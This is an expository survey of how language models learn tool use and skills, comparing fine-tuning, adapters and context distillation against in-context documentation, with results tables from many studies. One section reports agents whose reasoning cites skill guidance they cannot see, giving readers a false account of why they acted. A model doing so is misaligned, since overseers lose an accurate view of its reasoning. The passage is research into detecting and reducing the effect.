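Using a tool is a procedure with an exact format. If a model gets a tool's name or one of its fields slightly wrong, the call fails even when the model's overall approach is correct.

### The parts of a tool call

*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a name, a description, a list of parameters and a function. Only the first three appear in the model's context, as text. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model reads the request alongside the tool descriptions and judges whether a tool is needed. If one is, the model writes a call in a fixed format, and an application runs it.

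Suppose a maintenance engineer asks which failures of Chiller 6, a cooling machine, would show up in its sensor data. One useful tool lists a machine's known failures. Its documentation might read:

```
get_failure_modes: Lists the known ways in which a machine can fail.
  asset_name (text, required): the name of the machine
```

The model's call then looks like this:

```
get_failure_modes {"asset_name": "Chiller 6"}
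```

*Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a full answer to a question about a chiller takes four tool calls. The model has to look up the chiller's identifier, list its sensors, list its failure modes, and pass both lists to a tool that matches failures with the sensors that can detect them.

| Part of tool use | What documentation supplies | What training supplies |
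|---|---|---|
| Knowing that a tool exists | A list of the available tools | Memory of tools from the training data |
| Choosing a tool | What each tool does | Skill at matching requests to descriptions, or memory of which tool suits which request |
| Filling in the arguments | Field names and types | Skill at writing valid calls and finding the values in the conversation |
| Ordering several calls | What each tool needs and returns | Skill at planning, and practice with common sequences |
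| Recovering from errors | Which tools can replace each other, and when to retry | Skill at reading error messages and trying something else |

Developers have already trained current models to call tools in general, so the choice between fine-tuning and context is mostly about how to teach them the details of particular tools.

### A small model without descriptions

Shemla and colleagues tested whether training can replace documentation, using AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks with 23 tools. Tool descriptions take up about 2,200 of the 2,400 tokens in a typical planning prompt. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the descriptions in its context, to help produce about 1,700 training examples. They then trained adapters for two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B, on these examples with the descriptions removed.

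The models wrote plans for 30 new tasks but didn't carry them out. The tool-match score compares the tools in a plan with those in a reference plan. If each plan uses four tools and three of them appear in both, the score is 0.75. Gemini also rated each plan from 1 to 5.

| Model | Prompt length | Tool match | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained, without descriptions | 128 tokens | 0 | 1.88 |
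| Gemma, untrained, with descriptions | 2,400 tokens | 0.47 | 2.88 |
| Gemma, trained, without descriptions | 128 tokens | 0.64 | 3.60 |
| Qwen3, trained, without descriptions | 128 tokens | 0.61 | 3.78 |

Another training run with the same settings gave Gemma 0.65 and 3.88, so small differences in the table mean little.

Training clearly taught the models about the tools, since the untrained model scored zero without descriptions. But the results don't show that this knowledge works better in the weights than in context. Only the trained models had practiced this benchmark's kind of planning, and the comparison didn't include a trained model with the descriptions in its prompt. The ratings may also favor the trained models because Gemini helped write their training data, although these models had higher tool-match scores too.

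The form of the training data mattered a lot. Gemma was rated 3.90 when trained only on worked plans, but 2.59 when trained only on facts about the tools, such as which fields each one takes. The untrained model did better than 2.59 by reading the tool descriptions. There were fewer than half as many examples of facts as of plans, but the result fits the pattern of models memorizing documents without being able to use them.

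Training also damaged other abilities. On 100 general multiple-choice questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, and Qwen3's fell from 75% to 46%.

### When training pays for itself

Training Gemma cost about $3.67, for 56 minutes on a processor that costs $3.93 an hour. The shorter prompt saves about 2,270 input tokens per request. If a model of this size costs $0.10 per million input tokens, each request saves about 0.02 cents. The break-even point, as with computation, is the training cost divided by the saving per request.

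| What the calculation includes | Requests needed to break even |
|---|---|
| One training run | 16,000 |
| One training run, if reused text costs 90% less | 160,000 |
| All the experiments in the study, about $62 | 270,000 |
| One training run and an hour of labor at $100 | 460,000 |

The count restarts whenever a change to the tools requires retraining. A company that retrains monthly would need at least 16,000 requests a month, even if preparing the data cost nothing.

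Training saves more tokens when there are more tools. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that the definitions in a typical setup with five services take up about 55,000 tokens. Searching the collection and loading only the relevant definitions cuts this by more than 85%, so training would save only about 8,000 more tokens per request. Search also helps Claude choose a tool, because Claude gets worse at choosing when it has more than 30 to 50 tools.

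### Thousands of tools in the weights

Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTool*, trained a separate adapter for each of about 2,000 tools. For each request, a small additional network gives the candidate tools weights that add up to 1. The system then combines their adapters in those proportions:

θ* = θ + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …

Here Δ₁ is the first tool's adapter and α₁ is its weight. The table shows how often two models completed tasks on StableToolBench, which covers both single-tool and multi-tool requests.

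| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation in context | 56.1% | 58.1% |
| Documentation and examples in context | 65.7% | 67.0% |
| One adapter shared by all tools | 35.2% | 39.3% |
| One adapter per tool | 69.6% | 76.0% |

Separate adapters beat the best in-context method and cut the computation needed to answer by about 92%. Part of their advantage may come from having more examples. Training used an average of 75 per tool, while the in-context method used at most 40 because adding too many to the context lowered accuracy.

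The shared adapter did much worse than documentation. Yu and colleagues think it mixed up the tools and forgot some of them. A single adapter was enough for the 23 tools in Shemla and colleagues' study, so the number of tools may be the problem, although the two tests are very different. With separate adapters, though, the model can't use a new tool until someone trains an adapter for it.

These success rates don't measure how much a trained model knows about its tools. In *ToolSense*, Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026) investigated this using ToolGen, an earlier method that adds a new token to the model's vocabulary for each tool. They trained models on about 47,000 tools in two stages, first to memorize the tools' descriptions and then to match requests to tools.

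The practice requests were long and spelled out every detail. Hathidara and colleagues also wrote 500 shorter requests, closer to what a person would type, and multiple-choice questions about what the tools do. The search scores below show how often a suitable tool was among the top 50 results.

| Method | Detailed requests | Realistic requests | Questions about tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B after memorizing descriptions | 47.0% | 37.8% | 55.4% |
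| Gemma3-4B after practice on detailed requests | 95.7% | 43.8% | 31.4% |
| Gemma3-4B after practice on realistic requests | 86.6% | 87.8% | 26.0% |
| Ordinary search by similarity of meaning | 47.0% | 55.6% | – |

The first round of training made Gemma3-4B excellent at detailed requests, but the model still did worse than ordinary search on realistic ones. Training on realistic requests fixed this, so the problem was largely due to the narrow training data.

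Neither kind of practice preserved what the model had learned about the tools, and Hathidara and colleagues compare the resulting model to a lookup table. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The scores may understate what the model knows, though, because training it only to name tools could also make it worse at multiple-choice questions in general.

Other models retained much more. With one token per tool, Qwen3.5-4B scored 62% to 74% on the questions after practice, and Gemma3-12B scored 66% to 76%. Training can therefore teach a model about tools, but incompletely. The same models found a suitable tool for only 48% to 57% of the realistic requests.

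### Tools with poor documentation

Documentation can also be missing or wrong, and then a model has to learn by trying the tool. Hallinan and colleagues tested this by hiding information about simple functions, such as one that computes the area of a polygon. When GPT-5 had a description of each function but no list of parameters, it scored zero because it kept calling the functions without arguments.

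ToolObserver lets the model attempt the task and records its calls and the results. A second model uses this record to rewrite the documentation, and the first model tries again. This raised GPT-5's score from zero to 0.86, compared with 0.95 with perfect documentation. When GPT-5 started with only meaningless function names, it reached 0.80. An earlier method that tries out each tool separately before the task reached 0.44.

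Trial and error worked less well when the feedback was less specific. In a chess test, GPT-5 chose one of several chess programs to make each move. With no information about how strong the programs were, it picked the strongest 25% of the time. This rose to 29% after it learned from trial games, and to 100% when it had an accurate one-sentence description of each program. Losing a game gives little indication of which choice was wrong, whereas a failed function call usually produces an error message.

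ToolObserver stores what it learns as text, like the skill files that agents write from earlier attempts. Hallinan and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on the same trials, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning or stored text makes better use of them.

### Recovering from failed calls

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, directly compared training and context as ways to teach a model to recover from errors. They simulated failures such as timeouts and outdated data, leaving each call with a 60% chance of working normally. The failures cut Qwen3-4B's success rate on 402 customer-service tasks from 64.3% to 20.1%.

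One remedy was to give the model, in its context, a list of which tools could replace each other, rules for retrying, and estimates of how often tasks had succeeded after each kind of failure. The other was to train the model with reinforcement learning on similar tasks.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| Training | 26.4% | 37.4% |
| Guidance in context | 36.9% | 39.3% |
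| Both | 40.8% | 41.4% |

Guidance helped more than training, especially for the smaller model, and combining them worked best. But after each test task, the system updated its estimates based on whether the benchmark scored the model as successful. This feedback gave the guidance an advantage that it might lack in practice.

Little of what the 4B model learned about recovering from errors carried over to other tools. Without guidance, training on retail tasks raised its success rate by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a function-calling test. With guidance written for those tools, the gains were 9.0 and 5.0 points.

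### When the interface changes

Developers can replace a tool's documentation as soon as the tool changes, while trained knowledge stays the same until someone retrains the model. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested how much this matters in a simulated household with 13 tools. In the original version, a model goes to a drawer with the first of these calls. A mild change renames the tool and its field, and a larger one merges the 13 tools into five:

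```
Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")
ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the original tools with the reinforcement learning method GRPO and with GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that also assigns credit to individual steps. When they changed the tools, they updated the descriptions in the prompt to match. Some models had only one line about each tool, while others had detailed descriptions, plus a list of usable tools and a note of what they were carrying at each step.

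| Descriptions | Training | Original tools | Renamed tools | Merged tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | None | 7.4% | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| One line | GRPO | 55.6% | 54.3% | 2.7% |
| One line | GiGPO | 81.0% | 74.9% | 33.2% |
| Detailed | None | 29.0% | 26.3% | 35.8% |
| Detailed | GRPO | 77.9% | 74.8% | 53.0% |
| Detailed | GiGPO | 86.9% | 82.5% | 69.6% |

The trained models performed well with new names but less well with the merged tools. With one-line descriptions, the GRPO model did worse than it had before training. The GiGPO model used an invalid format, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, in 81% of its calls, even though the prompt gave the correct format. Correcting the documentation may therefore not be enough if the model has learned an older format.

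However, with detailed descriptions, both trained models still did far better than the untrained one on the merged tools, so they had learned something about household tasks that didn't depend on the exact calls. The detailed descriptions had to be present during training to help. Adding them afterwards to the GRPO model trained with one-line descriptions left its score on the original tools at 55%.

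A model trained to work without any descriptions, like the models of Shemla and colleagues, would have even less information and could not know that a tool had changed until a call failed.

A model that learns a tool from context can also make errors when the tool changes. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B with renamed fields, outdated examples and extra tools that resembled the right one. The extra tools caused most of the errors. The researchers then added a program that checks each call, tells the model what is wrong and asks for a correction. This raised accuracy on one benchmark from 58.0% to 80.5%, while simply asking again raised it by about 2 points.

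Stored text can also become outdated. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's saved notes on how to call a tool become invalid when the tool changes, and that few systems check for this.

### Skill that favors familiar tools

Even general training in tool use can favor particular formats. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as "requireUnique", when they edited files in the coding agent Pi. The edits were usually correct, but Pi rejected the calls because of these fields. Older Claude models didn't make this mistake. In one long session, Opus 4.8 made it about 20% of the time.

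Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models with Claude Code, its own coding agent, or something similar. Claude Code's editing tool has a different format, and Claude Code silently ignores unknown fields, so training with it wouldn't discourage a model from adding them. This is a hypothesis, because Anthropic hasn't published the details of that training. In Ronacher's tests, a strict mode that prevents the model from writing fields outside the tool's definition eliminated the errors.

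The makers of the coding tool Cursor have seen a similar effect. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* reports that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, which list the changes to make, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one piece of text with another. Models from either company can use both formats, but they make more mistakes and use more reasoning tokens with the unfamiliar one. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it learned in training. A company designing its own tools could do the same, which may be cheaper than fine-tuning a model or writing longer documentation.

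## Moving a skill from the context into the weights

A model can often apply a document in its context but make little use of it after ordinary fine-tuning on the same text. Context distillation improves what the model learns from training by having it work with the document in its context, then training it to behave the same way without the document.

### A model as its own teacher

The teacher is the model with some material c in its context, and the student is the same model without it. Training looks for new weights θ* such that, for a question x and any answer y,

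p(y | x; θ*) ≈ p(y | x, c; θ)

The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers, delete c from the prompts and fine-tune the student on the rest. In the addiplication example, the teacher reads the definition and works out that 3 and 4 give 28. The student trains on the question and the worked answer, so it lowers its loss by applying the rule rather than reciting the definition. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He et al., 2026) reports that Meta used this method to make Llama 2-Chat safer. The model wrote answers under safety instructions and then trained on them with the instructions removed.

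Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, measure how much of a context's benefit survives its removal. Their consolidation rate compares three scores:

rate = (score after training − original score) / (score with context − original score)

Only the "score with context" comes from a test with the material present. If a model scores 20% without a document, 80% with it and 65% after training, then training has gained 45 of the 60 points that the document adds, a rate of 75%. In their own method, the model generates questions that the material would help answer, answers them with the material in context, and trains on the results. After learning 50 changed facts one after another, a model with 14 billion weights had a rate of 88.9% and kept 99.8% of its original performance on other questions. AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts directly in the weights, had a rate of 22.7% and kept 96.0%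 of the original performance.

### Invented news and self-written questions

Park and colleagues created the New News dataset to test whether fine-tuned models can use what they have learned. It contains 75 invented news items, 15 each about mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and current events. Each item comes with five multiple-choice questions, most of which include a wrong option that looks right to anyone who hasn't heard the news.

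The questions vary in how much reasoning they require. In one news item, an astrophysicist has found a Morse code signal from an extraterrestrial civilization, and the model has to say whether we are alone in the universe. In another, Andres Patel has run 100 meters in 9.50 seconds, and the model only has to name the fastest man in the world. Park and colleagues wrote almost all the material by hand because OpenAI's reasoning models tended to produce vague news and questions that gave away the answers.

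They tested six Qwen2.5 models. The two smallest, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, struggled even with the news in context. For the other four, the gap between context and plain fine-tuning appeared in all five subject areas. Park and colleagues then had each model read the news and write its own training data, in one of three forms:

- Paraphrases restate the news.
- Implications describe what follows from it.
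- Questions and answers come from two separate conversations. The model writes questions in the first and answers them in the second, with the news in context both times. The training example contains only the question and the answer.

Each method produced 1,024 conversations per news item. The examples for plain fine-tuning were much less varied, because they combined only five requests and five reply templates with the same wording of the news. For the 14-billion-weight model, paraphrases were ineffective, implications helped, and questions and answers helped most. In mathematics and programming, larger models trained on their own questions and answers scored nearly as well as they did with the news in context. They gained less in the other three areas.

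Park and colleagues also trained every model on the questions and answers written by every other model. Good results required both the model writing the data and the model learning from it to be capable, though a strong model could still learn from a weaker model's data and outperform that weaker model. In mathematics, all models with at least 3 billion weights reached similar accuracy with the same amount of training computation. Since each example takes more computation in a larger model, this suggests that larger models need fewer examples, though Park and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

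Lampinen and colleagues similarly had a model draw inferences in context and added them to their training data, which improved how well fine-tuned models handled reversals and syllogisms.

### Why the news has to be absent

Including the news in the training examples removes almost all of the benefit. Park and colleagues put a short exchange containing the news before each self-written question and trained the models on the whole conversation. When tested without the news, the models had learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues call this effect contextual shadowing, and they found it at every model size and with all three forms of data.

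Their explanation follows from how training works. If a model gives the correct token a probability of p, one training step raises the model's score for that token in proportion to 1 − p. If the model gives "28" a probability of 0.99 with the definition in context and 0.1 without it, the increase is proportional to 0.01 with the definition and 0.9 without it.

| Training example | Probability of "28" | Loss | Size of the push |
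|---|---|---|---|
| Question with the definition | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Question alone | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |

The training push is 90 times stronger without the definition. When the definition is in the context, the model can already answer by reading it, so training has almost nothing to correct. Park and colleagues point out that the same could happen with ordinary documents. A textbook usually defines a term before using it, so training on the whole chapter may do little to teach a model to use the term from memory.

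### Deriving a training signal from a demonstration

A student trained on the teacher's answers only sees text that the teacher wrote, so it doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the student write the answers instead. The teacher has an expert's demonstration c in its context and assesses each token of the student's answer.

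They derive the training objective from reinforcement learning. Let pₖ be the current model and r(x, y) the reward for answer y. A common objective is to find a new model p that earns a high reward but stays close to the current one:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ pₖ)

Here E is the average over answers from p, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ:

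KL(p ‖ q) = E[log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)], with y drawn from p

It is zero when p and q are identical. The best solution to the first problem, p*, raises the probability of each answer according to its reward:

p*(y | x) ∝ pₖ(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r(x, y) = β [log p*(y | x) − log pₖ(y | x)] + a constant

Normally p* is unknown. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with the demonstration in its context is a good approximation of it. They substitute p(y | x, c) for p* and drop β and the constant, which don't affect which answers are best:

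r(x, y, c) = log p(y | x, c) − log pₖ(y | x)

An answer therefore earns a high reward if the demonstration makes it more probable. The average of this reward over the student's own answers is −KL(pₖ(· | x) ‖ p(· | x, c)), so increasing the reward means bringing the student closer to the teacher. The loss is

L(θ) = KL(p(· | x; θ) ‖ p(· | x, c; φ))

where φ stands for the teacher's weights, which stay fixed during each update.

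The reward also splits into a separate reward for each token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning typically gives only one score for the whole answer. If the student gives "28" a probability of 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward for that token is log 9, or about 2.2. If the student gives "12" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is about −2.5.

This derivation motivates the method that Shenfeld and colleagues used but doesn't describe it exactly, because they got better results by swapping the two distributions in the KL term. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A fixed teacher gave worse results, and using the latest student as the teacher made training unstable.

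### What self-distillation taught

To check their assumption about the teacher, Shenfeld and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a set of requests that each required a particular tool call. It got 42% right without demonstrations and 100% with them. Each demonstration was for the request the model had to answer, so it contained the correct call. The result shows that the teacher is reliable, but it doesn't measure a skill the student has learned through training.

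The trained student did better than ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations in all three areas tested: chemistry questions, tool calls and medical questions. In chemistry, the advantage was 4 percentage points for the 7-billion-weight model and 7 points for a model twice as large. A 3-billion-weight model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, probably because it couldn't make good use of the demonstrations.

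The student's own attempts were an important part of the method. On tool calls, training on answers the same teacher had written in advance worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than full self-distillation.

Self-distillation can also preserve a model's habit of reasoning before it answers. The medical demonstrations contained no long reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning on them lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by about 30%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened the responses by only 9%.

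For new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, such as the Myanmar earthquake. The articles contained about 200,000 tokens, and GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about them for training. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
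|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in context | 91% | 100% |

In the self-distillation row, the teacher had both the article and the correct answer in its context. When the teacher had only the article, the student scored 75% in the first column, lower than with ordinary training on questions and answers. GPT-5's answers therefore account for part of the result, and a model that had to teach itself from the articles alone would probably do worse.

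### Three ways to train on skill files

Skill files suit context distillation because agents load the same instructions repeatedly. Three methods from 2026 differ in where their training data comes from and what the agent must load afterwards.

*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent with reinforcement learning while gradually removing its skill files. For a set of simulated household tasks, the agent starts with six files, and the limit then falls to three and finally to none. The system regularly compares the agent's performance with and without skills on tasks related to each file, and keeps the files that still help most.

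Without any files, the resulting 3-billion-weight agent completed 87.9% of the household tasks, compared with 78.2% for a similar agent trained without skill files. On online shopping tasks, the scores were 66.4% and 56.3%. Taking the files away during training mattered, because when all six stayed until the end, the success rate dropped by 12 to 13 points once the researchers removed them.

*Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each skill file. The model reads the file, then writes requests that call for the skill and responses that follow the file's instructions. The adapter trains on these requests and responses without the file. Each adapter takes up about 24 megabytes, and the agent loads it in place of the file's text.

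With these adapters, Qwen3.6-27B solved 65 of 210 software tasks. It solved 59 with no skill and 54 with the full text of the relevant skill file. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment can't show how much of a skill's benefit the adapters preserve, because the text itself didn't help.

A control suggests that much of what the model gained from the adapters wasn't specific to the skill. On a selection of the tasks, the model solved 46.7% with the correct adapter and 35.6% with the adapter for the least similar skill. It also solved 35.6% when given the correct skill's text. The wrong adapter may have helped by giving the model general habits for software work, such as checking the result.

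*SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) starts with recordings of about 3.4 million real agent sessions. Agents loaded a skill file and kept working in only 3.2% of them, which is one reason to build common skills into the model. Claude Opus 4.8 selected good sessions that used widely applicable skills, such as debugging. It then helped delete the loading step, the file's text and references to the file, while keeping the work that followed. About 10,000 edited sessions passed checks.

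SkillCore is meant to leave some skills outside the weights, such as instructions for a company's private software, so the default training data also includes some unedited sessions, which teach the model to keep loading files when it needs them. Claude rated the trained models' work from 1 to 5.

| Training sessions | Change in rating, 8B | Loads specialized skills, 8B | Change in rating, 72B | Loads specialized skills, 72B |
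|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 50.0% | – | 65.4% |
| Skill files left in | +0.42 | – | −0.37 | – |
| Skill files removed | +1.23 | 13.2% | +0.45 | 7.0% |
| Default mixture | +1.00 | 52.6% | +0.22 | 65.8% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 54.4% for the smaller model and 24.8% for the larger one. Both figures come from models trained without the unedited sessions, and these models mostly stopped loading specialized skills. Models trained on the default mixture didn't have this problem, but they improved less, by 42.8% and 7.3%.

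The ratings also don't show whether the models could finish the tasks. Each model continued a recorded session for at most three turns, and any tool it called returned the result from the original recording. The smaller model improved about as much on tasks whose skills never appeared in its training data, so it may have learned good general working habits more than the content of particular skill files.

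### The three approaches against simpler training

The three studies use different models and tasks, so their results don't show which method is best. Liu, He and colleagues compared SKILL0 with simpler methods on the household tasks, using Qwen3.5-4B. None of the trained models had the skill file during the test.

| Method | Success rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without the skill file | 39.4% | – |
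| Untrained, with the skill file | 67.5% | – |
| SKILL0 | 81.0% | 19.1 hours |
| Fine-tuning on skill-guided attempts, file removed | 83.9% | 1.3 hours |
| Reinforcement learning without the skill file | 92.0% | 5.7 hours |
| Corrected fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 96.4% | 5.9 hours |

The times don't include preparing the training data. Reinforcement learning alone beat SKILL0 in less than a third of the time, whereas Lu and colleagues found that SKILL0 did better with older models. The best result came from fine-tuning on skill-guided attempts first, so the skill file was still useful as a starting point. A form of self-distillation, in which the model with the skill file assessed attempts made without it, fell to zero success in this test, so the stability of such methods is still a concern.

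Fine-tuning on the skill-guided attempts gives a consolidation rate of 158%, because the trained model did much better than the original model did with the file. It could do better because the researchers trained it only on successful attempts. To separate the effect of this selection from that of the skill file, they also trained the model on 773 successful attempts made without the file. This gave a success rate of 54.7%, compared with 82.5% for the same number of skill-guided attempts. Training on its own successes explains some of the improvement, but the skill file contributed more.

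Leaving the file in the training examples lowered the score to 71.5%. Contextual shadowing was therefore weaker here than in New News. This may be because a news item can determine the exact answer, while a skill file gives general advice and the model still has to learn how to act in each situation. Shadowing was stronger with adapters. On shopping tasks, an adapter trained with the file present raised the success rate from 6.8% to only 11.0%, while one trained without the file raised it to 36.6%.

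### References to guidance that isn't there

Deleting a skill file from the training examples can leave references to it in the agent's reasoning. Liu, He and colleagues call this context misalignment. In one example, an agent solving a visual puzzle wrote that it needed to create a file "according to the task guidance". The agent could see the guidance when it wrote this, but the guidance was removed before training, so the model was rewarded for citing something it couldn't see.

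Between 18% and 75% of the successful training attempts contained such references, depending on the task and model. After full fine-tuning, the models cited guidance that was not there in 12% to 46% of their test attempts. With an adapter, the rate reached 80% on one set of tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a similar problem in student models that began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", even though they had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly prevented this.

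These references didn't stop the agents from completing their tasks, but they make an agent harder to supervise. A person who reads its reasoning will get a false account of why it acted. The agent might also follow remembered rules when they conflict with its current instructions.

Telling the model not to mention the skill file made the problem worse. On household tasks, the share of affected attempts rose from 39% to 52%, partly because the model began to cite that instruction. Most of the references remained after further reinforcement learning without the file, because the reward depended only on success.

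A more effective solution was to find the affected sentences and leave them out of the loss. Liu, He and colleagues trained a detector that uses how much less probable each sentence becomes when the file is absent, along with the model's internal representation of the sentence. The detector needs the representation because removing the file also makes many legitimate plans less probable. With full fine-tuning, this method reduced references to missing guidance by 73% to 95% without significantly reducing success. For the smaller model, it excluded at most 1.2% of the training tokens.

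### Forgetting other skills

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with six general tests, including knowledge questions, programming and instruction following. Ordinary fine-tuning on a new skill substantially lowered the average score, while self-distillation caused no significant drop. When they taught one model all three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, but with ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell as soon as training moved to the next.

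Self-distillation probably causes less forgetting because its targets are closer to what the model would already write. On tool calls, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 for the teacher and 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found that limiting how much a model's answers change during training helps it retain facts it already knew. But self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, because the student has to write new answers throughout training.

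### Weaker learning from context

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using material in its context. Park and colleagues found that in most training runs, as models got better at answering questions about news from memory, they got worse at answering the same questions with the news in context. Longer training often restored this ability.

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) use a simplified model to explain how this can happen. The model predicts a number y from a list of d numbers, x. The correct y is a weighted sum of the entries in x, plus random noise. The model can infer the weighting from worked examples in the context, and fine-tuning can store one particular weighting in the model.

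The model has a single attention layer. In such a layer, queries and keys determine which tokens the model draws on, and values determine what it takes from them. Write σ² for the noise and S for the average squared size of the part of y that the model could predict. Lee and colleagues prove the following errors for the task used in fine-tuning:

| Training | Error without examples | Error with very many examples |
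|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | σ² + S | σ² |
| Fine-tuning all attention weights | σ² | σ² + S |
| Fine-tuning only the values | σ² + 2S/(d + 4) | σ² + S/(d + 4)² |

With d = 5, σ² = 0.1 and S = 1, full fine-tuning lowers the error without examples in the context from 1.1 to 0.1, but raises the error with many examples from 0.1 to 1.1. Full fine-tuning removes the query and key settings that let the model learn from examples, because answering without examples doesn't require them. Training only the values keeps those settings and gives errors of about 0.32 without examples and 0.11 with many.

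A test with Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern. Full fine-tuning on humanities questions improved the model's answers without examples but made them worse with seven examples in the prompt. Training only the values gave a similar improvement without making the seven-example answers worse. When Lee and colleagues also trained the model on prompts with examples, it used examples better in the humanities but worse in science and mathematics. The proof covers only a very simple network, and the language model test is small, so the results identify a possible cause but don't show that it explains what happened in New News.

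### How much of the gap comes from storage

The disaster test gives a rough estimate of how much the training method matters, because every row uses the same model and articles. On direct questions, the model scored 82 points lower after training on the articles than with the right article in context. Training on questions and answers instead recovered 71 of those points, and self-distillation recovered another 9. On indirect questions, the gap was 93 points, and the same two changes recovered 73 and 18, again leaving 2. For a small set of facts, nearly all of the gap came from the training data and objective rather than from storing the facts in the weights.

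This was a favorable case, because GPT-5 wrote the training questions and the teacher had the correct answers. When models wrote their own questions and answers for New News, a larger gap remained in three of the five subject areas. Storage also becomes a bigger problem as the number of facts grows, as Lin and colleagues found when they moved from a few thousand pages to all of Wikipedia.

Storage itself seems to matter most when the model has to combine two new facts, since the self-patching results suggest that the necessary information is often in a layer where the model can't use it.

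There was no sign that storing the household procedures in the weights hurt performance, since the trained models did better than the original model with the skill file. However, these procedures consist mostly of general strategies. Zhang and Qi warn that an adapter may lose rare exceptions and exact settings that a written file keeps, so a long manual full of such details could still be more reliable in context.

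## Whether context can supply a skill the weights lack

When a document in the context lets a model do something it couldn't do before, it may have brought out an existing ability, which is elicitation, or supplied a new one, which is acquisition. The argument that context can only elicit goes as follows:

1. A frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay the same, can carry out only computations that its weights support.
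2. A new skill needs a new computation.
3. Therefore context can't give a frozen model a new skill.

The first premise is true but rules out less than it seems to. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible input, and the context is part of the input. A computer's processor is fixed in the same way, yet it can run programs written after it was made.

The second premise is the weak one, because "computation" can mean a single step or a whole procedure. Every new skill needs a new procedure, but many need no new steps. If the weights already let the model perform each step and follow instructions, they may already let it carry out the new procedure.

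### A rule made of familiar steps

Addiplication is a counterexample to the second premise if "computation" means a single step. The model can already add and multiply, but its weights don't contain the definition of addiplication. If the definition were (x + y) · x, then 3 and 4 would give 21 instead of 28, and a model that can follow one definition can follow the other. The context supplies the rule and elicits arithmetic the model can already do, so the model has a new skill for as long as the definition stays in the context window.

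Much larger tasks can also consist of familiar steps. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) had a coordinating model write code that splits a long input and sends the pieces to separate model calls. Each call gets a short task of a familiar kind, even when the whole task is new. After training on 32,000-token inputs, the system also improved on 132,000-token inputs about a different subject. The training loss covered only the coordinator's output, so the model got no direct practice at the pieces, but its skill at splitting up the task came partly from training.

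Knowing how to do each step of a task isn't always enough for a model to complete it. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) reports that a model working from examples also has to recognize that the task combines several skills and match each skill to the right step. A written rule can supply this information, but the model still has to follow the rule reliably. In SkillsBench, the weakest of the models compared earlier also gained the least from expert skill files.

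### A skill that no text conveys

Some skills are hard to put into words. An expert may spot a forged signature without being able to say how. A guide can tell the reader to look for hesitant strokes, but that helps only a reader who can already see hesitation in a stroke. A model without that ability needs a new way to tell inputs apart, so the second premise holds in this case.

Examples in context may help more than instructions, but the model still has to interpret them with its existing weights. In tests with Ghosh and colleagues' artificial languages, unfamiliar symbols hampered in-context learning more than fine-tuning, which is indirect evidence of this limit.

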